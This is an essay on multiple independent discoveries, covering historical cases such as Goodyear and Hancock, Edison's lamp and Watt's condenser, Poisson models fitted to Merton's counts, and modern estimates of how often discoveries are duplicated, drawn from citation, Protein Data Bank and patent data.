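Copying is the plainest way for a discovery to fail to be independent, and the usual example is vulcanised rubber. Raw rubber goes sticky in summer and brittle in winter. Around 1839 the American Charles Goodyear found that heating it with sulphur prevents both problems. He was slow to patent the process, and in 1842 samples of his rubber reached Britain, where Thomas Hancock, who ran a London rubber business, examined some of them. Hancock filed for a British patent on heating rubber with sulphur in November 1843, a few weeks before Goodyear tried to. He acknowledged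 seeing the samples but denied analysing them, and in court in the 1850s, chemists testified that nobody could have worked out the process from a finished piece.

If Hancock did work it out from the samples, he is no evidence that vulcanised rubber would have appeared without Goodyear. Their two patents, dated close together in different countries, would look like a doublet on a list but would really be one invention and a copy. Patent disputes over aircraft raise the same worry. Lemley says Glenn Curtiss's planes quickly surpassed the Wright brothers', but the Wrights sued Curtiss for infringing their patent on a flight-control system.

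Lemley answers the claim that copying explains most multiples by citing evidence that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers. This is good evidence that copying is uncommon among the people whom patent holders sue, but weaker evidence that those people invented the same thing as the patent holder, because a broadly worded patent can cover a product quite unlike anything its owner has built.

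Even by Hancock's own account, he had learned from the samples that somebody had solved the problem. Such news can be enough to lead someone to the same invention. In 1609 Galileo heard that a Dutchman had made a tube that made distant things look near, and he soon made one too. By his own account he worked it out from the theory of refraction. The news contained no instructions, but from it he knew that such a tube was possible and roughly what kinds of things to try. *If we can't agree on Edison's light bulb in 2017* (2017), a post on the patent-law blog IPBiz, quotes a passage in which Lemley thinks it plausible that Edison moved faster on the lamp because he knew others were working on it.

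Even false news of another person's success can influence an inventor. Bell testified that Helmholtz's apparatus for producing artificial vowel sounds had "incited" him to similar experiments. He later explained that he had misunderstood a description of the apparatus and believed that Helmholtz had already sent vowels along a wire.

When the second person had only heard news of the first person's discovery, the first person's contribution was partly to make the second discovery happen sooner. Without the Dutch spyglass, Galileo might have made a telescope ten years later, or never thought of it. We can't tell which from a list of multiples, since it records only that he made one.

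The most common kind of dependence is a shared literature. Hall and Héroult had both read Deville on aluminium. Brooke notes that Darwin and Wallace each remembered the economist Thomas Malthus at a critical moment. Morse's telegraph depended on Joseph Henry's work on electromagnets. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper given at a history-of-science meeting in July 2026, widens Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation to twenty. It reports that virtually all of them either had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and that Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had realised. It also finds that the chemist Justus von Liebig's confused ideas about a "vital force" set both Mayer and Helmholtz thinking about how living things produce heat and do work. Contact as well as reading therefore linked the pioneers, which makes energy conservation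 a poor example of independence whether or not their discoveries count as the same.

Kang and Bekkers tried to measure how much such contact matters. They studied one working group of 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile phones, whose records list who attended each meeting and what documents the members received. The data cover 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms. For pairs of patents from different firms, they checked whether both followed the same meeting, so that both firms had the same information about the problems to solve, and whether the inventors had attended it. They used software to judge whether the two inventions were similar, and patent examiners' decisions to judge whether they were identical.

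Shared information and personal attendance each made parallel inventions more likely, and attendance had the stronger effect. It made similar inventions up to about five times as likely, though the likelihood still reached only about 2.3 percent at most. Some of this effect may be due to selection, since firms send engineers who already work on what the meeting will discuss, and two such engineers might have had similar ideas without ever speaking. Phone standards are also an unusual setting. Rivals meet every two months to agree on common goals, so they work in much less isolation than most scientists do. Still, the study shows that patents that look like independent multiples can come from people who attended the same meeting.

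### What a shared source does to the argument

Shared sources are consistent with the cultural explanation, and Merton's version of conditional inevitability predicts them. It would be harder for him to explain how two people reached one result from unrelated starting points. Lemley cites a similar argument from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, that when people guard their knowledge closely, few can invent and simultaneous inventions are rare, and that wider access to knowledge makes both inventions and coincidences more common.

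That seems right as an account of why multiples happen. It also means that the discoverers are less independent than their number suggests. Suppose a discovery needs some earlier piece of work, which appears in time with probability *s*, and that once it has appeared each of *n* searchers succeeds with probability *p*, without affecting the others. The chance that at least one of them makes the discovery is

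*s* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With *s* at 0.7 and *p* at 0.5, two searchers give a chance of about 53%, and ten give very nearly 70%. Even a thousand would not raise it above 70%, because adding searchers protects only against individual failures, and the source they all rely on can still fail.

Whoever controls a source that several discoverers share can affect all of them at once. If the members of 3GPP had dropped a feature from a planned standard, in the same week engineers at dozens of firms would have lost their reason to work on it. No single firm could have had that effect by withdrawing its own engineers. The same applies to AI laboratories that read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

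This kind of control mostly ends with publication. Nobody in 1880 could have made the chemists of Europe forget Deville's book. The source may also have been replaceable. If Deville had written nothing, somebody else might have interested a fifteen-year-old in France in aluminium, and in that case *s* was close to one all along. To find out, we would want to study people who could not have shared a source, such as scientists cut off from each other by war, but they are scarce.

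### Edison's lamp and Watt's condenser

Lemley's article is the boldest recent use of multiples. He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show "almost all of them" to have been invented at nearly the same time by two or more independent teams. He walks through 33 famous inventions, and draws a conclusion about the law: if patents exist to reward inventions that other people in the field could not have made, then few inventions deserve one. (Lemley doesn't want to abolish patents, and suggests that they may be useful because they make inventors race.)

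John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied to Lemley's article in 2011, while it was still a draft. They checked four of its 33 cases, rejected all four, and asked why anyone should trust the other 29. Lemley answered in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that four cases do not disprove a claim about what is generally true, and that his critics had not challenged the telegraph, the telephone or the computer. If the four cases had been a random sample, the criticism would be serious, because even if half of Lemley's cases were unsound, four random ones would all be unsound only about one time in twenty. But these were among the best-known cases, and whether each one is sound depends a good deal on how specifically one describes the invention.

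In the draft, Lemley wrote that Edison "did not invent the light bulb in any meaningful sense". By his account, William Sawyer and Albon Man had patented an incandescent lamp, Swan had one in England, and Edison had found a better filament, made of bamboo. Howells and Katznelson replied that the Sawyer and Man lamp lasted only a few hours, while Edison's invention led to one that lasted a hundred times longer. They added that the courts had found the Sawyer and Man patent invalid and that Edison's invention had no simultaneous rival. IPBiz also quotes them pointing out that Edison's basic patent never mentions bamboo.

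They thought Edison had invented a thin carbon filament with a high electrical resistance, and said everyone else was using thick carbon rods with a low one. A higher resistance reduces the power wasted in the supply wires. A lamp of power *P* and resistance *R* draws a current of √(*P*/*R*), and supply wires of resistance *r* waste the square of that current times *r*, or *Pr*/*R*. Raising the lamp's resistance a hundredfold, at the same power, cuts the current to a tenth and the waste to a hundredth. An electric company could then use thin, cheap copper wires and connect many lamps in parallel, so that each stayed lit when its neighbour was off. Some years after Edison's patent, Sawyer still insisted that a lamp's resistance should be as low as possible.

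Lemley partly conceded this point. The draft said that modern bulbs work on Sawyer and Man's principle. The 2012 version of *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, as quoted by IPBiz, says that they work on the high-resistance principle and calls higher resistance "a useful contribution". The published text still describes that contribution as the discovery of a type of bamboo.

Lemley's best point is about Swan, whom he accused his critics of ignoring. Simonton also pairs Swan with Edison when he cites the lamp as a multiple. Swan had independently made a glowing carbon lamp in England by early 1879, but its carbon was a thick rod of low resistance. He made thin filaments only after newspapers had described Edison's lamp. Swan and Edison are therefore a good doublet for "an incandescent carbon lamp", but a doubtful one for a lamp that an electric company could supply to a whole street, because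 Swan could have known of Edison's lamp before he made his thin filaments. Without Edison, someone else would probably have worked out the wiring calculations before long, but neither Swan nor Sawyer had done so by 1879.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. Howells and Katznelson rely heavily on patent claims and judges' decisions. IPBiz (2016) does the same, quoting the trial court's finding that Edison was the first to design a carbon specially for high resistance. The legal scholar Lea Shaver, who sides with Lemley in a 2012 article discussed in IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016), distrusts court opinions as history. Shaver has a point, though the physics of the wires doesn't depend on any court. Lawyers write a claim to set an invention apart from everything before it, so anyone who defines inventions by their claims will find few multiples.

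The steam engine is a weaker case for Lemley. He says, and nobody disputes, that James Watt did not invent it. Older engines condensed the steam by cooling the whole cylinder with cold water at every stroke, then wasted fuel heating it up again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. This improvement would be a multiple only if somebody else had also come up with a separate condenser. Lemley quotes a historian's remark that others "were experimenting along similar lines to Watt", and the remark is based on a patent that Watt's opponents cited against him.

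In their second reply, on the patent website IPWatchdog (2011), Howells and Katznelson said that the remark is not on the page Lemley cites or anywhere else in the book. They added that a court had upheld Watt's patent despite the earlier patents cited against it, so the inventions must have differed. Lemley had objected that patents of the time contained no claims, and they answered that Watt's listed the parts of the invention in numbered articles, which served the same purpose. Lemley's failure to name a second inventor of the separate condenser matters more than the exchange about claims, because "along similar lines" could describe anyone who was trying to save coal.

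Watt's lack of a co-discoverer doesn't make him irreplaceable, though. Lemley also cites the economists George Selgin and John Turner, who argue that Watt's patent may have hastened a different engine, because rivals who could not use the condenser went back to high-pressure steam, which others had given up as obsolete. A high-pressure engine needs no condenser because it releases its used steam into the air, and engines of this kind later pulled trains. One engine could replace the other for many purposes, even though nobody would list the two as a multiple.

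## What chance models say about the distribution of multiples

Merton and Barber's list has 179 doublets, 51 triplets and only a handful of multiples with six or more discoverers. Counts would fall off in roughly this way if many people picked problems independently and at random. Several researchers have therefore used the counts to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody makes. If there are many of these, invention is much less inevitable than a long list of multiples suggests.

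### Price's apple pickers

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people picking apples. A thousand ripe apples hang on a tree, and a thousand pickers each grab one at random. Some pickers get an apple to themselves, some grab the same apple as others, and some apples stay on the tree. Each apple represents a discovery that existing knowledge has made possible, and the number of people who grab it is the number who make that discovery.

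Each picker misses a given apple with probability 999/1000, so all thousand miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. About 368 apples therefore stay on the tree, even though there are as many pickers as apples.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Suppose *n* people each have a small chance *p* of making a particular discovery, and that they succeed or fail independently. The expected number of discoverers is μ = *np*, the Poisson mean. To find the chance that exactly *k* people succeed, multiply three things:

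- the number of ways to choose the *k* people, which is close to *n*ᵏ/*k*! when *n* is large
- the chance that all of them succeed, which is *p*ᵏ
- the chance that everyone else fails, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, or close to e^(−μ) when *p* is small

Since *n*ᵏ*p*ᵏ is μᵏ, the result is the Poisson formula:

P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / *k*!

With *k* = 0 this reduces to e^(−μ), the chance that nobody makes the discovery. The table gives the results for a few values of μ.

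| μ | Nobody | One person | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The formula also helps determine how much duplicated effort is worthwhile, a problem that Merton posed but did not solve. He wanted enough people working on a problem to make a solution likely, but not so many that the last ones added almost nothing. Effort that adds 0.1 to μ raises the chance of a solution from about 10% to 18% if μ starts at 0.1, but only from 95.0% to 95.5% if μ starts at 3.

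"Nobody" here means nobody in the period the model covers. If the pickers came back every generation with μ still at 0.85, 43% of the apples would be left after one round, 18% after two and 8% after three. This assumes that people keep looking and that their chances do not fall as they use up the obvious approaches.

### Fitting the formula to Merton's counts

We can't find μ for Merton's list by taking an average, because the list leaves out singletons and the discoveries nobody made. But we can find it from two neighbouring grades. In the Poisson formula, P(3)/P(2) = μ/3, so 51 triplets and 179 doublets give

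μ = 3 × 51/179 ≈ 0.85

and e^(−0.85) is about 43%. Along with the 179 doublets, the model implies about 420 singletons and 490 possible discoveries that nobody made.

This estimate is a problem for Merton's view that singletons are the cases that need explaining. It implies that singletons are the most common kind of discovery and that the failure of most searchers is enough to explain them. Multiples would outnumber singletons only if μ were above about 1.26.

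The formula does less well with the higher grades:

| Grade | Merton and Barber's count | Poisson, μ = 0.85 | Price's tree, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The second column matches the first two counts only because we used them to calculate μ. It predicts about 13 multiples of grade four or higher, but Merton and Barber counted 34. Price's thousand-apple model comes closer, but it still predicts only half a case at grade six, where there were eight. The real distribution has a heavier tail, with more cases at the high grades than the formula predicts.

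Other pairs of grades show the same problem. If one Poisson mean described the whole list, every pair would give about the same μ. The ratio of quadruplets to triplets gives a μ of 4 × 17/51, or 1.33, and the ratio of quintuplets to quadruplets gives 5 × 6/17, or 1.76. With these values, the share of discoveries that nobody makes would be 26% or 17%, respectively, instead of 43%.

The list may also underrepresent doublets, because Merton and Barber could use only recorded cases, and historians are more likely to miss a coincidence between two people than a quarrel among six. If half of all doublets but no triplets were missing from the records, the true μ would be about 0.43, and 65% of possible discoveries would never be made.

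### Chance, zeitgeist and genius

The psychologist Simonton tested Price's suggestion in a 1978 study, using the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. According to *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of Simonton's summaries of his own publications, the Poisson formula predicts almost all of the variation in how many multiples there are of each grade.

With μ at 0.85, the formula accounts for more than 99% of the variation between grades in Merton's counts, even though it fits the high grades badly and predicts only about a thirtieth of the sextuplets. This is possible because measures of explained variation depend mostly on the large counts, which here are the doublets and triplets. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

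Simonton concluded in 1978 that historians had probably undercounted multiples, especially those with few discoverers. He also concluded that discoveries were improbable enough for a large proportion of attempts to fail completely, so technical advance was largely indeterminate. Luck, in his view, played such a big part that the "great genius" theory was no more tenable than social determinism.

A larger study in 1979 covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Simonton compared three explanations: chance, genius, and the zeitgeist, the view that a culture produces its discoveries when it is ready for them. Two of his four tests examined the distribution of grades, first for all the multiples together and then within single disciplines. The other two examined whether a scientist's eminence was related to taking part in multiples and to making the discovery first. Chance performed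 best across the tests, followed by the zeitgeist.

Looking within disciplines was sensible, because pooling fields that differ greatly in size can produce a pattern that none of them has alone. The tests on eminence are harder to interpret, because historians search the papers of famous scientists more thoroughly than those of obscure ones, and so are more likely to notice when someone else made the same discovery as a famous scientist.

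"Chance" is also easy to misread here as "accident". The Poisson formula requires only many searchers, each with a small chance of success, who succeed independently of one another, and they could all be reasoning carefully. It doesn't depend on accidental discoveries such as X-rays, radioactivity and penicillin, which Simonton lists in *Creativity in Science* as support for the chance view of creativity.

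The same book describes how the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, over eight lunches, asked eight applied mathematicians for a smooth function to fit some data. Five found one within minutes, unknowingly reproducing Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, part of the work that won Planck a Nobel Prize. The mathematicians used logic, but from outside, each attempt looks like a random draw with a five-in-eight chance of success. If eight people with that chance worked separately, they would all fail only about once in 2,500 tries.

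But Simon had given the people at lunch clean data and told them what kind of answer to look for. Physicists in the 1890s first had to get the measurements and decide that the curve mattered. The success rate at lunch shows how replaceable Planck was for the last step, but it is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

Simonton calls the chance view "strikingly incompatible" with the zeitgeist view. I would put it less strongly,

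since μ is the number of searchers times each one's chance of success, and a culture's schools, tools and interests affect both. A social determinist can accept the Poisson formula and simply say that culture drives μ up until e^(−μ) is negligible. The disagreement is then about how large μ is, and for which discoveries. Simonton's 1979 study seems to allow for this, because it ends by combining the main features of all three theories in one probabilistic account.

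### When news of a discovery travels

The pickers in Price's model can't see one another, but scientists can learn of each other's discoveries from journals. In 1983 Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a model in which each discovery makes another discovery of the same thing less likely, because news of the first stops other people from continuing. Statisticians call this negative contagion. The model expresses Merton's idea of interrupted multiples mathematically, and Brannigan and Wanner thought it explained the counts better than the simple Poisson formula.

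In a simple Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. Negative contagion, in which each discovery discourages the next, makes high grades rarer, so the counts should have a variance below the mean. If each discovery instead encourages the next, high grades become more common and the variance rises above the mean.

Simonton replied in 1986 that the mean and variance are so nearly equal that the two models make virtually the same predictions. Both imply that multiples are rarer than singletons, and rarer even than "nulltons", possible discoveries that nobody makes, which make up over a third of the total. He then estimated the contagion from three collections: his own, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's. It was small and positive in all three, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's argument required it to be negative.

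This is a good reply to their particular model, but it doesn't show that news has no effect. News can stop one rival and encourage another, as a rumour of the Dutch spyglass encouraged Galileo, and the two effects may partly cancel out. The counts can also look like positive contagion when discoveries don't affect one another at all. If some ideas are easy and others are hard, several people discover each easy one and nobody discovers the hard ones, which spreads the counts out just as contagion would. Either explanation can produce the same standard distribution, the negative binomial, so we can't tell from the counts alone which is true.

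### The same list with no missed discoveries

A deeper problem with the estimate that nobody makes 43% of possible discoveries is that it extends a curve into a region with no data. Simonton found this problem himself in another 1986 paper. He ran six computer simulations that started from the same chance mechanism and then added complications: ideas could run out, people could hear of others' successes and failures, and some problems could be harder than others. The simulations produced the same distribution of grades for multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

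A small change to Price's story shows how this can happen. Suppose that the pickers don't reach just once, but keep reaching for each apple until somebody has it. It then takes a while for word to get round, and in that time a few more hands may land on the same apple. Every possible discovery now has at least one discoverer, and the number of *additional* discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The chance of grade *k* becomes

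P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λ^(*k*−1) / (*k* − 1)!

The ratio of triplets to doublets is now λ/2, so Merton's counts give λ = 2 × 51/179, or about 0.57. With that value, the model predicts about 10, 1 and 0.2 multiples of grades four, five and six, compared with 11, 2 and 0.3 in Price's version with μ at 0.85. Both match the doublets and triplets exactly but predict too few multiples of higher grades. Yet in Price's version 43% of possible discoveries are never made, while in this model all of them are.

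The 43% therefore comes largely from assuming that each picker reaches once and then stops. Which model is more realistic depends on the problem. Chemists wanted cheap aluminium for decades and kept trying, which is much like reaching until somebody has the apple. Hardly anyone in the 1860s was counting peas to find laws of heredity. A search can also stop because people lose interest or a funding body closes a programme, which the second model assumes never happens.

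### Easy ideas and hard ideas

The heavy tail in Merton's counts suggests that discoveries don't all share one value of μ. A problem that occupies every physics department in Europe will have a higher μ than one that interests two people. If each picker still reaches once but μ differs from apple to apple, the list of multiples becomes a much worse guide to the whole tree.

Take 1,000 possible discoveries. Let 900 be hard or unfashionable, with μ = 0.1, and let 100 be obvious next steps, with μ = 3. The expected results are:

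| | 900 ideas with μ = 0.1 | 100 ideas with μ = 3 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 814 | 5 | 819 |
| One person | 81 | 15 | 96 |
| Two or more | 4 | 80 | 84 |

About 90% of the discoveries in the first group are never made, compared with 5% in the second and 82% across the whole tree. But 80 of the 84 multiples come from the second group. A historian who collected all 84 would therefore see almost only ideas that were close to inevitable, and might wrongly conclude that discoveries in general are too.

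Fitting a single Poisson formula to the 84 multiples would not correct the mistake. They include about 26 doublets and 23 triplets, which give a mean (μ) of roughly 2.6. That would imply that people miss only about 8% of possible discoveries, when the true figure is ten times that.

The mixture also explains why different pairs of grades in Merton's list gave different values of μ. Ideas discovered by four people are easier, on average, than ideas discovered by two, so the values 0.85, 1.33 and 1.76 describe progressively easier ideas. Ideas with one discoverer or none must be at least as hard, on average, as the doublets, so their average μ can be no higher than about 0.85. If we take Merton's counts at face value, any mixture of this kind implies at least 420 singletons and 490 missed discoveries alongside the 264 multiples, so people miss at least 42% of the total.

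There is no matching upper limit. We could add 10,000 ideas with a μ of 0.001 each, and they would produce about ten singletons and almost certainly no multiples. Merton's list would look the same, while the share of ideas that nobody found rose above 90%. (The lower limit, for its part, holds only if people stop looking whether or not anyone has succeeded, so it doesn't refute the version in which they keep going.)

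The division into easy and hard ideas is an invented example, but something like it is plausible. Clancy reviewed attempts to measure how often people duplicate discoveries, and concluded that duplication is fairly common for ideas already known to be big and much less common for the rest. One reason may be that more people work on an idea when they know it is big.

The value of μ also depends on how finely we divide discoveries. If "an electric lamp" counts as one discovery, several inventors are pursuing it and μ looks high. If every filament design counts as its own discovery, the same inventors are spread over many discoveries and μ is low for each. The models require a fixed set of possible discoveries, and nobody has a natural way to count them.

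### A long tail in modern citation data

Li and colleagues had far more data than Merton. They began with 40 million journal articles and looked for multiples by means of the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. For any paper, let *N*ᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is

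D = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

It runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 1 if later papers cite it but never cite its references. If 200 later papers cite only the paper, 100 cite it along with its references, and 200 cite only the references, it scores 0.2.

They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and grouped those that had the same most-cited reference. A group of two was a doublet, a group of three a triplet, and so on. They used a language model to help identify breakthroughs, and compared 624 multiples from these data with older lists.

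High-grade multiples were much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. Li and colleagues found the same in three other collections: Merton's 264 cases, a set of 1,434 that they attribute to Simonton, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, where they counted similar proteins as the same discovery. They conclude that the Poisson model is wrong, but that Merton was right to call discoveries inevitable, because they arise from historical context, not isolated genius.

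The Poisson model probably does fit poorly, at least in the form that uses one μ for all discoveries. Merton's small list already shows the misfit, and finding it in structural biology as well makes bad record-keeping a less likely explanation. The argument from this misfit to inevitability is much weaker, because all four collections contain only discoveries that somebody made, so none shows directly how many others people missed.

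If anything, a long tail should make us expect more missed discoveries. A mixture of ideas with very different values of μ produces a long tail, and for a given average μ, variation in μ always increases the share of ideas that nobody finds. In the example of 1,000 ideas, the average μ is 0.39. People would miss 68% of the ideas if all had that same μ, but they miss 82% with the mixture.

The method of finding multiples also has problems. Li and colleagues argue that disruptive papers answer the same question as the work they displace, because a paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. But the 292 fields are broad, with one covering all of molecular biology, and 38% of the pairs don't share a field at all. Famous references also have more successors of every kind, so a paper with ten thousand citations has many more chances to collect several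 disruptive ones than a paper with two hundred. Citation counts have a very long tail, which may explain some of the long tail in multiples.

One of their main examples is also a doubtful case of independent discovery. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an alternative to James Watson and Francis Crick's. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model, and they also had some of her measurements. Li and colleagues themselves say in the heading of their chart of the grades that multiple discoveries are "not independent". If so, their multiples are poor evidence that any of the discoverers was replaceable.

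The disruption index can hide even the clearest multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) considers two papers that make the same discovery, where later papers cite both and ignore everything earlier. Each of the two scores 1. Suppose one author hears of the other paper in time to cite it. Later papers that cite both then appear to rely on the citing paper's references, because the other paper is now one of them. These later papers all move from *N*ᵢ to *N*ⱼ, and the citing paper's index drops from 1 to −1.

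Co-discoverers often cite each other out of courtesy. When Alan Turing learned in 1936 that Alonzo Church had already shown that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic, he cited Church and added an appendix relating their two approaches. Later papers that cite both men therefore lower Turing's index. In Li and colleagues' data, such a citation can push one member of a pair below the 0.2 cut-off, so that a real doublet looks like a singleton.

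Kim and colleagues built another measure of disruption from more than 55 million papers. It gives each paper two positions on a kind of map, one based on the work it grew out of and one based on the work that grew out of it. The further apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper. Because the positions depend on the whole network of citations, one extra citation barely moves them. The ten papers on which this measure and the older index disagreed most all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs that the older index had obscured.

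Kim and colleagues' measure was also better at identifying important work. Among papers with similar numbers of citations, those that scored higher on it were more likely to have won a Nobel Prize, while a higher disruption index made no detectable difference. This weakens the case for using the index to identify breakthroughs, as Li and colleagues do. But the new measure doesn't count multiples accurately either, because Kim and colleagues' simultaneous breakthroughs include cases where the same authors published one discovery in two papers.

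Li and colleagues word their claim more carefully towards the end. They write that science still depends on money, equipment and collaboration, but that these affect only the form and timing of breakthroughs, not whether they happen. Their data can't support that last point, because a breakthrough that never happened has no citations to count. They also concede a good deal by accepting that money affects timing, because people decide what to fund.

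## How often discoveries are made more than once

Merton and Barber took their 264 multiples from cases that historians had recorded, and Li and colleagues started from papers that other scientists had cited at least a hundred times. Neither collection shows how often a discovery has a second discoverer, because neither includes the total number of discoveries. Merton and Barber's cases would be 26% of all discoveries between 1600 and 1950 if scientists made 1,000 in that period, but only 0.03% if they made a million.

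A longer list of multiples would not help much, because famous cases are the easiest to add. Historians and lawyers have gone through Bell's papers line by line, but hardly anyone has looked for a rival to the inventor of a slightly better valve. Famous discoveries would therefore dominate the list even if people duplicated obscure ones just as often. When Lemley writes that almost all new technologies have parallel inventors, he means significant technologies, and the surveys he cites can't support the claim for minor ones.

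Clancy collected studies that come closer to measuring the rate of duplicate discovery. Most of them start from a whole population of projects, papers or patents and count the duplicates.

### Scientists who came second

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He asked them, among other things, whether another scientist had ever published their discovery before they could. More than 60% said yes, according to Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974). Clancy reports that this had happened to 63% at least once and to 16% more than once.

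That is the risk over a career so far, which may include dozens of projects. A better guide to the risk for one project is the 1.2% who said somebody had already beaten them to their current one. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their current project and that the risk is steady throughout, so doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project.

The two answers are consistent only if the typical respondent had already done about forty projects, since a 2.5% risk per project gives 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. Few scientists have done that many before nearing retirement, so the real risk per project was probably higher. The wording may explain part of the gap. A scientist who dropped a project after seeing a rival's paper would have moved on by the time the questionnaire arrived, and would not be counted in the 1.2%.

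Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, leave better records because journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either becomes public, neither can have copied the other's result. The archive also keeps the slower team's structure, even if no journal publishes it.

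Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races between teams. They treated two proteins as the same if the archive placed them in a group whose sequences were at least 50% similar. One race involved the enzyme complex Pdx-P450cam. A team at Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, collected its data that September. Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. The Leiden team learned of the rival structure while its own paper was under review, and described the key feature as "essentially identical with ours".

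Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving just under 5% of the projects. They estimated a 2.9% chance that, after a team deposited its structure, a rival's would be released before the team's own.

That figure leaves out most of the duplication. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. They found 1,778 of these, against 979 late losers with comparable records, so including them nearly triples the count. Teams that gave up on learning the news never deposited anything, and are missing even from the larger number. The denominator is also too big for our purpose, because it includes many follow-up structures of proteins that somebody had already solved. The archive sorts its proteins into about 30,000 groups at the 50% level, and 1,611 races would be about 5% of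 those. (This is rough, since the two counts don't cover exactly the same years.)

Hill and Stein then asked structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them into print on a promising finished project aimed at a top journal. The average answer was 27%. The actual figure for the most similar projects was 8.1%.

This weakens Merton's argument that scientists' secrecy shows how many rivals they have. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) does report that only 13% of experimental biologists in 1998 felt safe discussing current work with everyone doing similar research, and that worry about rivals was the factor most closely related to secrecy. But if the worry is three times the risk, many of the rivals scientists fear don't exist. The biologists may have been thinking of looser overlaps than two teams solving one protein, which would make their guess closer to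 the true risk.

### Shared words and paired papers

Most fields have nothing like a protein sequence to show that two teams did the same thing, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Painter and colleagues used vocabulary. They listed the technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then searched papers from 2007 to 2011 for new ones. A new word usually meant somebody had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

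Clancy thinks the true figure is closer to 2–3%, because some of the 197 came from one author publishing two papers. A shared word is also weak evidence of a shared discovery, since two papers could both borrow the word "microbiome" and make different points about it.

Michaël Bikard used citations instead. When scientists credit two teams with one finding, they tend to cite both papers side by side in the same brackets. Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for papers that others repeatedly cited this way and found 10,927 pairs. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he explains that some pairs are more alike than others, and that users can set their own threshold with four measures, such as how similar the texts are and how many months apart the papers came out.

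A pair of papers could qualify only if each had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers in PubMed met these conditions. If all of them did, the rate is about 0.04%. If one in ten did, it is 0.4%, and if one in a hundred did, it is 3.7%. As Hill and Stein point out, the method also misses cases in which one discoverer got nearly all the credit, because a paper that was never published, or that everyone ignored, can't be cited in the same brackets as the winner's.

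Software searches for multiples can also return false matches. Kim and colleagues searched 332,518 physics papers for pairs from the same year that later papers used in nearly the same way, and found 18,417 candidates. They checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 belonged to independent discoveries, 30 came from authors who had split one result across two papers, and 16 were neither.

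### Patents that collide

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if someone else had filed first. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the Patent Office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that this is about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, a period he starts and ends two years earlier to allow time for each decision.

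That is at most a hundredth of the rate for papers, and I doubt that inventors are so much less likely to invent the same thing independently. An interference occurred only if an examiner noticed the overlap and the parties thought the patent was worth fighting over. Inventors who narrowed their claims to avoid overlapping would not be counted.

Clancy gets a much higher figure from rejected applications. Examiners used about 14% of the 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 as grounds to reject someone else's application, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty. Often the applicant only had to narrow a claim. In another set of applications, examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some point, but only 32% ultimately failed for any reason, so at most 57% of those rejected for lack of novelty can have failed. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8%, Clancy's rough upper bound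 for the share of patents that someone reinvents over a decade.

Even this could be too high, because it includes people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get an adaptation past the examiner, or too low, because it omits people who searched the records, found the patent and stopped.

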